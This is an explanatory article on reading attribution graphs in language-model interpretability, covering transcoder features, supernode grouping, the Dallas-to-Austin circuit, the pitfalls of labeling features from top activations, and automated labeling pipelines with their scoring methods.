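# Feature Labeling, Supernodes and the Human Reading of Attribution Graphs

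## Attribution graphs and what a reader must add to them

An attribution graph maps the computation by which a language model produced one output, usually a single next word, from one prompt. Researchers use these graphs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings. Most nodes are small internal units called features, and the edges measure how strongly each node influenced the others and the output. Software can compute the graph, but someone has to name the features and decide which ones belong together before the graph explains anything. Researchers base the diagrams of labeled boxes and arrows that they publish as "circuits" on this interpretation.

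The current method dates from 27 March 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained how to compute and read the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had already traced circuits through a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Two months after the March papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free code library and an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, so anyone can now make a graph for their own prompt.

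### Features and transcoders

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position with a large set of neurons.

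Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units for a diagram. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept across many neurons. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers while keeping nearly all of its own units at zero on any given token. Those units are the features. Since few can be active at once, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

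Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A feature in a CLT reads the residual stream x at one layer, and the activations of all the features at that layer are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold to zero. Each active feature then writes to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. (A per-layer transcoder is simpler: its features write to a single layer.) The training objective adds the squared gap between the real MLP outputs and the reconstructed ones to a penalty on feature activity. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was still 21.7%. So the features account for a good deal of what the MLPs do, and leave a gap that the graph has to show somehow.

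### Nodes, edges and pruning

The graph for a prompt has four types of node. Two of them, the prompt tokens and the candidate next tokens, are easy to read because they are text. The third type is the active feature, which has a separate node for each token position where it fires. The fourth is the error node, which represents what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

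An edge is a direct linear effect of one node on another. From a source feature s to a target t, its value is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation changes the target's input, summed over every route that doesn't pass through another feature. In an invented example, a Texas feature has activation 5 and a weight of 0.4 onto a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the edge between them is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If all the edges into the Austin feature add up to 8, its input before the threshold is 8, and the Texas feature supplied a quarter of it. Effects that run through an intermediate feature appear as paths of several edges.

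The arithmetic works out this cleanly because the method holds part of the model fixed. Attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, are nonlinear, so Ameisen and colleagues freeze them at the values they took on the prompt, along with the factors that normalize the residual stream. As a result, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For their prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph correctly traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but this explains little. It leaves out the more informative step, in which attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt.

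Pruning ranks nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keeps the top-ranked nodes that together carry about 80% of it. It then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the influence left in the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. They find that the default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten.

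A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is too much to take in at once. Size is also not the only thing that makes a graph hard to read.

### The Dallas prompt

The standard example in this literature is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", sometimes with "Fact:" in front. A capable model completes it with "Austin". The model might have memorized the answer to the whole prompt, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

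Lindsey and colleagues read Haiku's graph as mostly the latter. In their diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which leads to "say Austin". A second chain runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The word "say" marks an output feature, which promotes a token or a category of tokens rather than detecting something in the text. They also found direct positive connections from the Dallas features to Austin, a shortcut that skips Texas. To check their reading, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

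Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that describes the open-source library, repeated the exercise on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their annotated graph is public, and its web address lists every node that the analyst kept. A typical entry is 20_15589_9: layer 20, feature 15589, token position 9. Nothing in that string mentions Texas. The analyst sorted 19 such nodes into five groups:

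| Analyst's label | Token where the features fire | Nodes (layer_feature) |
|---|---|---|
| capital | capital | 1_1000, 3_13984, 4_7671, 6_4662, 15_4494 |
| state | state | 0_13727, 6_4012 |
| Texas | Dallas | 4_13154, 7_6861, 14_2268, 16_25, 19_7477, 20_15589 |
| preposition followed by place name | is | 18_6101, 19_1445 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | is | 7_691, 16_4298, 17_7178, 21_5943 |

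The second and third columns come from the computation, as do the edge weights, which the table omits. A person supplied the first column and decided that these nodes make five groups rather than three or twelve. All six "Texas" nodes sit on the token "Dallas", and the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the prompt. The example's famous intermediate step therefore depends on someone having looked at those six features and judged that they are about Texas. That judgement may well be right, and the intervention experiments are decent evidence for it, but the edge weights can't establish it. Feature 15589 of layer 20 also fires one token later, on "is". The analyst kept that node but left it outside the Texas group.

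### From graph to circuit

Getting from the numbered nodes to a published diagram takes five steps.

1. Label. The analyst opens a feature, reads the text excerpts on which it fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and gives it a short name.
2. Select. The analyst pins the nodes that seem to matter, often working backward from the output along the strongest edges. The pinned nodes form the subgraph.
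3. Group. Nodes that play the same part on this prompt go together into a supernode, which from then on counts as one unit with one label.
4. Draw. Supernodes become boxes, the main connections between them become arrows, and the rest of the graph drops out of the picture.
5. Test. The analyst suppresses or amplifies a supernode's features in the original model and checks whether the other supernodes and the output change as the diagram predicts.

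In practice people go back and forth between the first three steps, but the order still matters. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda warned that a researcher who sees a feature's activating text first may look only for circuits that confirm the first impression. To guard against this, they ran nine blind case studies, working out what a feature responded to from the circuit alone. Researchers usually label the features in attribution graphs without this protection, though Lindsey and colleagues did settle their labels and groups before they measured the results of any intervention.

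Each of the reader's contributions discards some information. One of the "Texas" features in Haiku fires on text about law and government in Texas. The legal side hardly matters for this prompt, so the short label is reasonable, but it would be a poor label for a question about Texas courts. Selecting which features to include in the account discards more than labeling does. Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late-layer feature in the Dallas graph that pushes *against* saying "Austin" just when "Austin" is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, which has no role in the two-step account.

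A reader must also turn the graph into a story, and details can be lost in the process. The paper reports two-step reasoning that coexists with a shortcut. Anthropic's summary of the same analysis for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), omits the shortcut and describes Claude as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Someone who read only the summary would have a simpler picture of the model than the researchers do. The researchers acknowledge this kind of loss in general, calling their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

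Human choices affect the graph even before a reader starts labeling it. Its size depends heavily on the transcoder and the pruning threshold. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2 2B, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) shows a heavily pruned graph with 42 features, built from per-layer transcoders. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) used a CLT and a different threshold and got 1,182. The hand-annotated version uses 21. In the Haiku study, the reader's judgement entered before pruning was finished, because Lindsey and colleagues tagged some key nodes so that an extra round of pruning would keep them. It is still useful to separate the computed graph from what the reader adds, because two people who use the same model, transcoder and threshold will get the same nodes and edge weights but may label and group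 the nodes differently.

Few readers now start with unlabeled features. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes how Neuronpedia shows a machine-written description when the user hovers over a feature. This description serves as a first label, but readers still have to select and group the features themselves.

### The cost in hours

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, not including testing. The standard figure seems to come from this estimate. Patel and colleagues credit them for "one to two researcher-hours" per fully annotated graph. Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for an experienced circuit tracer and cite another publication led by Lindsey. Anthropic estimates "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words.

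These numbers agree, but they are hardly independent, and the original is an impression from the people who built the interface. It also describes only cases where the method works. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't report how long the failures took, and some graphs are presumably easy to give up on, but if failures took as long as successes, each useful circuit would take closer to four to eight hours.

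Reading an attribution graph takes one to two hours, which is manageable for a handful of case studies. But *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organisations, reports that people made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia within months of the launch. Reading them all would take one person roughly three and a half to seven years of full-time work. The same review lists automating supernode grouping, path-finding and testing among the field's open questions.

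## Working out what a single feature means

Transcoder features don't come with names, and nobody can read their meanings from the learned weights by eye. Analysts instead infer what a feature means from its behavior. Every box in a supernode diagram starts from these inferences.

### The evidence for a label

Most analysts start with the top activations, the excerpts where the feature fires most strongly. Software finds them by running a large body of text through the model, then displays them with the triggering tokens highlighted. If the highlighted token is "Texas" in every excerpt, the reader has a decent first guess. But the list includes only text that turned the feature on, so the reader can't tell which similar text leaves it off. The list also doesn't show what the feature does once it fires. A feature that fires on "Texas" might promote "Austin", "Houston", or nothing recognisable.

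The interface that Ameisen and colleagues built also samples excerpts at weaker activation levels, down to zero, and these can look quite different from the strongest ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an example from a model that sorts news stories by topic. One feature's strongest excerpts are about bombs and nuclear weapons. At weaker levels, it also fires on "troops", on an attack, on a threat from Pakistan and on the word "states" in a plan for autonomous states. The label "nuclear weapons" fits only the strongest excerpts, while "conflict" fits most of the range but leaves out what the strongest excerpts have in common. The paper reports that this pattern is common. Weak examples can help the reader notice that a label is too narrow, but they are noisy and rarely suggest a better one.

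Logit effects are evidence about the other end of the feature. For each token v in the vocabulary, the direct effect is roughly

effect(v) = d · u_v

where d is the feature's decoder vector (what it writes to the residual stream when it is on) and u_v is the vector with which the model converts its final state into a score for v. The tokens with the highest and lowest values make up the list on the feature's page. No text sample goes into this calculation, so it avoids the biases of any particular corpus.

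In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether such lists predict a feature's effect on the output. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which predate transcoders and reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating what its MLP layers compute. Most careful tests of single features use SAEs, and it is natural to assume that the results carry over to transcoders, but this remains an assumption. Liu and Deng picked features whose top ten tokens formed a coherent cluster, switched each one off, and measured the change in the score of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of the same size without a coherent cluster. So a coherent list does predict what the feature does to the output.

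The list covers only a feature's direct effect on the output, so a feature that works through later features may matter a great deal even if its list is full of junk tokens. Accordingly, Ameisen and colleagues find the lists more meaningful in later layers. Even a clean list can be ambiguous. One feature in Liu and Deng's sample promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", so it clearly concerns trust, but the list doesn't show whether it represents trust or the lack of it.

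When excerpts and logit effects don't settle the matter, analysts look at which features feed into the unknown one and which it feeds. This helps most in the middle of the network. The obvious weakness is that the neighbors' labels are guesses too. A less obvious one appears when an analyst looks beyond a single prompt, at the fixed weights that connect features everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest such weights for a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer research model and found many connections that had no clear link to games. With millions of features writing into the same residual stream, pairs that never fire together can still have large weights between them by accident. The researchers got a more sensible list by rescaling each weight V from feature i to feature j:

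rescaled weight = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Here a_i and a_j are the two activations and E is the average over a large body of text, so a connection counts for little if the source is rarely active when the target is. The drawback of this fix is that some tiny weights rank near the top because the two features often fire together.

### Input features, output features and the middle

Input features are the easiest to label. They fire on one token or a few closely related ones, and they are common in early layers. Birardi and Paulo give the example of a feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B whose activation reaches 8.8 on "iPhone" and only 0.6 on "Apple".

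Output features, which get the "say X" labels, are common in late layers. They are fairly easy to interpret if the reader looks at the word *after* the highlight. A "say Austin" feature fires just before the model produces "Austin", so its excerpts may highlight "is", "in" or a comma. The highlighted tokens alone will look like a jumble of small words, but the logit effects usually show which word the feature promotes.

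Liu and Deng's measurements support this division by depth, at least for one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they counted the features that line up with a coherent set of tokens on the input side and, separately, on the output side. The input kind is very common in the first layers and almost gone after the first third of the network. The output kind starts near zero and passes 50% at the last layer. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, both counts are high at each end and low in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to write them out, so this test has trouble telling the two kinds apart. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting layers, but the curves kept their shape when they varied the thresholds.

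Middle-layer features are harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues describe them as more abstract, but some may not represent any word-like concept. Attention works by matching a "query" from one token against "keys" from others, and Liu and Deng found SAE features at every depth that specialize in changing the next layer's queries or keys. Overall attention involvement peaks in the middle layers. Switching off a query specialist changed attention at that position far more than switching off a matched comparison feature, with median ratios from 43 to over 2,000. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so their edges omit this effect. An analyst could therefore give such a feature a sensible name based on the text it fires on and still miss its main function.

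A feature's type can also depend on where it fires. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets and found features for candidate rhyme words active on the line break, before the model had started the next line. A planning feature from a separate poem fires on the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings. Its excerpts make it look like a plain detector of the word, but its position in the poem is the evidence that it can also serve as a plan to use the word later.

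### Addition, where the answer can be checked

For most features, there is no known correct answer to check an interpretation against. Ameisen and colleagues found an exception in small-number addition. They took all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted the activation of each feature active on the "=" token on a 100-by-100 grid, with one number on each axis. In this "operand plot", a diagonal line means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid of points means it depends on the last digits. Because the plot includes every problem in the domain, it completely describes the feature within that domain.

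The researchers checked the labels they had given features from ordinary text excerpts and report numerous mistakes. One feature that matters for 36+59 fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They had labeled it "the sum ends in 5" because of what came after it in the excerpts. The sum ends in 5 in 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, but the 6-and-9 pattern covers at most 200 of those, even counting both orders. For example, the sum of 17+18 ends in 5, but neither number ends in 6 or 9.

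The mistake also matters for the circuit. A 6-and-9 feature is a step on the way to the answer, like an entry in a lookup table, whereas a sum feature is already part of the answer. Some intermediate step of this sort has to exist. Suppose a feature receives information about each number separately. Its input before the threshold is then a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, and it follows that

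input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is also positive, and the feature also fires on a sum of 4 or 6. So no feature can pick out "the sum is 5" in one step. An analyst who used the wrong label would draw a circuit that computes the sum in one step, which the model's arithmetic rules out.

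The team also had trouble telling apart features that track rough size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but it was hard to know from the excerpts whether that was true or whether those inputs were just common in the text. The team had these problems even though they are experienced readers and arithmetic has crisp definitions. Ameisen and colleagues wonder how much worse the problems must be for the "dozens of gradations of refusal features", for which nobody can draw a grid like the operand plot. The operand plot also covers only "calc:" prompts, so it doesn't show what the same feature does in a news article.

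### Feature 74108

For features that respond to ordinary language, the closest equivalent of an operand plot is a handful of test sentences. Birardi and Paulo call theirs probe prompts and generate them automatically, but a person can also write them by hand. Their main example is feature 74108 in layer 20 of a CLT for Gemma-2-2B.

On the Dallas prompt, the feature fires only on the final "is", with an activation of 3.6. An analyst who saw only this might label it "detects 'is'" without testing it further. The table gives the feature's activations on the Dallas prompt and on five probes.

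| Prompt | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | "is" (3.6) |
| A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas | nowhere |
| The capital city of Texas is Austin | "is" (26.3) |
| A state in the United States is Texas | nowhere |
| The primary city serving as the seat of government […] is the capital city | "as" (17.0), "the" before "seat" (20.9), "is" (29.9), "the" before "capital" (62.9) |
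| The state in which a city is located is the state containing | nowhere |

The first label does not fit the probe results. The feature fires on only two of the six occurrences of "is" in the five probes, and it fires most strongly on a "the".

The next step is to look at the text that follows each activation. The word "capital" comes right after the strongest one. A model that processes text from left to right has no access to later words, so a feature that fires before a word presumably reflects what the model predicts will come next. That makes this an output feature, as one would expect at layer 20 of 26. Birardi and Paulo relabel it "say (capital)" and report that the tokens it fires on consistently share only their position immediately before "capital".

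The relabeling is a clear improvement, but their description doesn't quite match their own data. Only one of the five activations on the probes comes immediately before "capital". The others come before "Austin", before "the capital", and around the start of "the seat of government". In all five cases, a capital is about to be mentioned, whether by name, by description or by the word itself, so "say something about a capital" fits them all. It also fits the Dallas prompt, where the next word is "Austin". The narrower label might still be right, since two active probes are weak evidence. The feature's logit effects would help to decide, by showing whether it promotes the word "capital" or the names of cities. Testing the feature on a sentence about investors raising capital would also help, because the same word has a different meaning there.

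The feature's activation on the Dallas prompt is also only about 6% of its highest value in the probes. This puts it at the weak end of its range, where labels are least dependable, regardless of what the feature means at full strength.

### The BERT illusion

Researchers have known for some time that top examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran the model on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron, they then took the ten sentences from a given source that activated it most.

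Neuron 221 is the best-known case. In the Quora dataset, the sentences that activate it most are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, they are sentences about historical events that begin with a date. In the novels, they describe people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Most readers would have found any one of these patterns convincing, but each dataset suggests a different meaning for the neuron.

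To find out how general this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction in the model's activation space, or a random draw. The two annotators assigned to each set both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the random draws, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources, and random directions yielded patterns 82% of the time, though there is no reason to think they are meaningful units. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents anything.

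Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each text source covers only a narrow range of possible English. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along *any* direction tend to resemble each other. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others; one annotator averaged 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

This probably applies less to transcoder features than to BERT's neurons. Training pushes sparse features to be off almost all the time, unlike a random direction. The excerpts for attribution graphs also highlight individual tokens, whereas the BERT study used one summary vector per sentence. Ameisen and colleagues draw their excerpts from several corpora, including chatbot conversations, which is close to what the BERT paper recommends. But when excerpts are pooled across corpora, the top ten can still all come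 from the one corpus where the feature fires most strongly.

Newer work on sparse features has found a milder version of the problem. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently between datasets. Simple classifiers trained on the model's raw activations also performed inconsistently on new data, so the problem is not unique to sparse features.

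Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ran the most direct test of what a feature's top examples leave out. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, without any label for the feature, and asked it to write ten similar texts. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature, for 2,061 features from a very large SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of those that didn't activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves. The texts were therefore fair tests, and the features do fail to fire on some text that closely resembles their top examples.

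Tian and colleagues write that "many" interpretable features have this problem. They found it in only 6% of their sample (82 of 1,347), but the sample leaned toward easy cases. They had started with 10,000 features and dropped those that were too rare, along with those that often failed to fire on their own excerpts once the text was cut to ten tokens on either side. Those failures show that a feature's trigger can lie outside the snippet a reader sees. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger, probably because specific features take over cases from general ones, leaving what Ameisen and colleagues describe as a feature for U.S. cities *except* New York and Los Angeles. So if no "Texas" feature appears in a graph, the model may still be representing Texas through some other feature.

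### Knowing the prompt

The BERT annotators didn't know which sets of sentences were supposed to share a pattern. An analyst with an attribution graph always knows the prompt, usually knows the answer, and often has a theory about the steps in between. If a feature has several uses, the analyst will tend to read its excerpts as evidence for the use that fits those expectations.

One of Birardi and Paulo's examples seems to have too narrow a label. For a prompt about the painter of *Nighthawks*, their method names a layer-4 feature "Hopper", after the token where it fires most, and they describe it as anchored on the artist Edward Hopper. The feature fires at about 21 on "Hopper", but it also fires on "paintings" (10.1), "painter" (7.5) and "artworks" (6.1) in a probe that names no artist. "Painters and painting" looks like a better label. The probes couldn't have distinguished the two labels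 because Hopper is the only painter they name, but adding a sentence about another painter, such as Vermeer, might have been enough to do so.

A feature can also combine unrelated uses. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they deliberately included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan", since only its response to "Michael Jordan" matters for that prompt. This is reasonable, but it depends on the analyst correctly judging which use applies, and the excerpts alone aren't enough to determine that.

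Several precautions take little effort. An analyst can label features before looking at the graph. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did the reverse, working from the circuit without the text. An analyst can also write down a label and then look for a sentence that should prove it wrong, or check how strongly the feature fires on the prompt and read excerpts where it fires about that strongly instead of those where it fires most strongly.

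### How good a label has to be

Lindsey and colleagues call their feature labels "very rough interpretations", and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their readings are usually "much too coarse" to match when a feature fires. They say that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs.

The edges in an attribution graph don't depend on the labels, so a bad label can't add a connection to the graph. A label can also harmlessly omit aspects of a feature that the prompt doesn't involve, as with the Texas law feature in the Dallas graph.

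The reply works, though, only if the labels correctly identify both the facet active on the prompt and the feature's type. Calling a lookup step a sum, for example, removes a step from the circuit. Type errors also accumulate along a path. If each label on a four-step path had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 66% of the time.

That calculation depends heavily on independence. If an analyst labels every feature from its excerpts alone and then finds that the "capital" features feed the "say a capital" features, that is evidence for the labels, because random mistakes would seldom match the edges so well. But analysts label the difficult middle-layer features partly by looking at what they connect to, so some of the agreement between labels and edges comes from the labeling itself, and a coherent story is weaker evidence than it seems.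 Mistakes biased toward the expected story are worse than random ones because they make the graph look more orderly.

The conclusions also can't be more specific than the labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzed 722 SAE features that people had annotated by hand for an earlier project on circuits. It found that 82% of them shared their label with at least one other feature, and 40% with at least nine others. On average, knowing the label narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about seven features. This ambiguity doesn't undermine a claim like "something about capitals promotes Austin", which holds for any feature with that label.

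Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Each feature that an analyst might have given that label fired on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specialized as the transcoder grew. Two diagrams can therefore both contain a box labeled "say 'during'" yet share no features, which is a serious obstacle to claims that reach beyond one prompt.

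## Feature labels written by language models

Labeling the 30 million features of Haiku's largest CLT at two minutes each would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write most labels. This is called automated interpretability, or autointerp. An "explainer" model reads the evidence about a feature and writes a label, and a "scorer" model tests whether the label predicts how the feature behaves.

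### How the pipeline works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages of text on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 fired, along with the activations, and asked it for a short explanation of the neuron. To score each explanation, they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and asked it to predict the neuron's activations on a piece of text. OpenAI's summary reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. About one in 300 neurons (a little over 1,000 of 307,200) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

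Part of the trouble was that neurons respond to several unrelated things, and other researchers soon applied the method to SAE features instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, then scaled it up to millions of features and released an open-source pipeline that much later work builds on. It runs in four steps:

1. Run the model under study over a large text sample (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature fires.
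2. Choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, mark the tokens on which it fires, and list the activation strengths.
3. Ask the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, for a concise description of what the marked text has in common.
4. Give the scorer the label and a mix of excerpts on which the feature does and doesn't fire, and check whether it can tell them apart.

In one example, the excerpts included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer described prepositions and verbs that express directional movement, often a return or reversal.

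The excerpts chosen in step 2 affect the label a good deal. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only top activations, it wrote specific labels that missed many of the feature's weaker activations. When they sampled evenly across activation strengths, the labels covered more of the activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrates scoring with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. These mistakes affect the three main scores differently, as some invented numbers show.

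Simulation scoring is the original method. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations p and the true ones a:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

where p̄ and ā are the averages. Take the eight words "Please don't stop the bus at this stop". The true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A scorer with the broad label predicts 8 for both occurrences of "stop", which gives r = 0.65. If the sentence ended in "corner" instead, the same label would get a perfect 1. Researchers have traditionally run simulation only on excerpts where the feature fires, and few of those contain a second, misleading "stop", so simulation is lenient toward broad labels.

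Detection scoring is simpler, because the scorer only judges whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. Suppose the scorer sees ten excerpts. The feature fires in five of them, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop". Of the five inactive excerpts, two mention a bus stop. With the broad label, the scorer accepts all five active excerpts but also the two about bus stops. With the narrow label, it rejects all five inactive excerpts but misses the two with "won't stop". Both labels score 8 out of 10, so telling the two mistakes apart requires counting wrong acceptances and misses separately. The score also depends on the choice of inactive excerpts. If they were random text without the word "stop", the broad label would score 10 out of 10.

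In fuzzing, software marks a token in each excerpt, sometimes one on which the feature fires and sometimes another, and the scorer decides whether the marking is right. The broad label could easily get 10 out of 10 because it names the right token. Paulo and colleagues recommend using fuzzing and detection together, because a label that does well on fuzzing and worse on detection probably describes the token but not the context.

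Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Writing labels for that many features costs only about $20, so by their figures testing a label with detection or fuzzing costs around thirty times as much as writing it. They also had people rate how well 81 labels matched the text. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

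Researchers still use detection. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies it to a language model designed so that few of its neurons are active at once. A scorer classified 20 held-out excerpts per neuron and was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for neurons in an ordinary model of the same width. Some newer work also tests how well a label predicts activation strength. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer must sort documents into bands by how strongly they activate the feature, from inactive to strongest. A label that fits only the top activations should do badly on this test.

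### Short labels for attribution graphs

Neuronpedia's older labels came from a method based on the one by Bills and colleagues. The explainer model was given only top activations and tended to describe the highlighted token, so it often mislabeled output features. In June 2025, Lin introduced a replacement, np_max-act-logits, which also gives the explainer the tokens that immediately follow the strongest activations and the tokens that the feature most promotes. If the tokens after the activations share a pattern, the explainer must answer in the form "say [the pattern]". The instructions also forbid padding such as "tokens related to the word".

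Lin gives three examples from the Gemma-2-2B transcoders:

| Layer_feature | Older method | np_max-act-logits |
|---|---|---|
| 20_14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| 21_5943 | a mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
| 21_11060 | a 23-word description | "sounds" |

Short labels matter in a graph because a reader has to scan dozens or hundreds of nodes, but the word "say" matters more. In the Dallas graph, "capital" and "say a capital" are separate steps, and a reader who can't tell them apart can't follow the path from the question to the answer. Lin ran the new method on layers 16 to 25, the last ten in the model, because output features are common there. Neuronpedia made the results its default labels for those layers. Lin expects the method to do worse on subtle patterns across longer stretches of text, but had not found a clear case.

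In the hand-annotated Dallas graph, the analyst put feature 21_5943 in the group "capital cities / say a capital city". The machine label is far better than the old one, but it omits both "capital" and "say", even though the explainer based it on the tokens that the feature promotes. A reader who relied on it could mistake this output feature for one that detects cities in the text.

The label "say 8" carries the opposite risk. The feature's top activations all come just before an 8, but Lin notes that the tokens it promotes have nothing to do with the number. The label is therefore based on what comes next in the excerpts, not on any measured effect. The feature may raise the score of "8" indirectly, through later layers, or it may just fire where an 8 is likely. Amplifying the feature and watching the output would help show which is true.

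Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to write new labels for each graph. They instruct the model to treat "say X" as a stronger claim than "X" and to use it only when the evidence is consistent. They give it five excerpts, the most promoted and suppressed tokens, and the prompt that the graph comes from. The prompt helps the model choose between several meanings, but it can also bias the model toward the expected story, as it can human analysts. They try to limit this bias by allowing the model to use the prompt "only for disambiguation". On the Dallas prompt, at least, the model still labeled one feature "capital (economics)", because the feature's excerpts are about loans and capital markets. That label is a fair description of the feature in general, but someone still has to work out what the feature does in a question about Texas.

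### How accurate the labels are

Patel and colleagues tested their labels on the features in 15 public graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In description detection, a model was given the evidence for one feature and had to pick its label from ten candidates, nine of which belonged to other features. It was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In text detection, the model was given one label and ten excerpts and had to pick the five excerpts that came from the feature. On average it found 85.4% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

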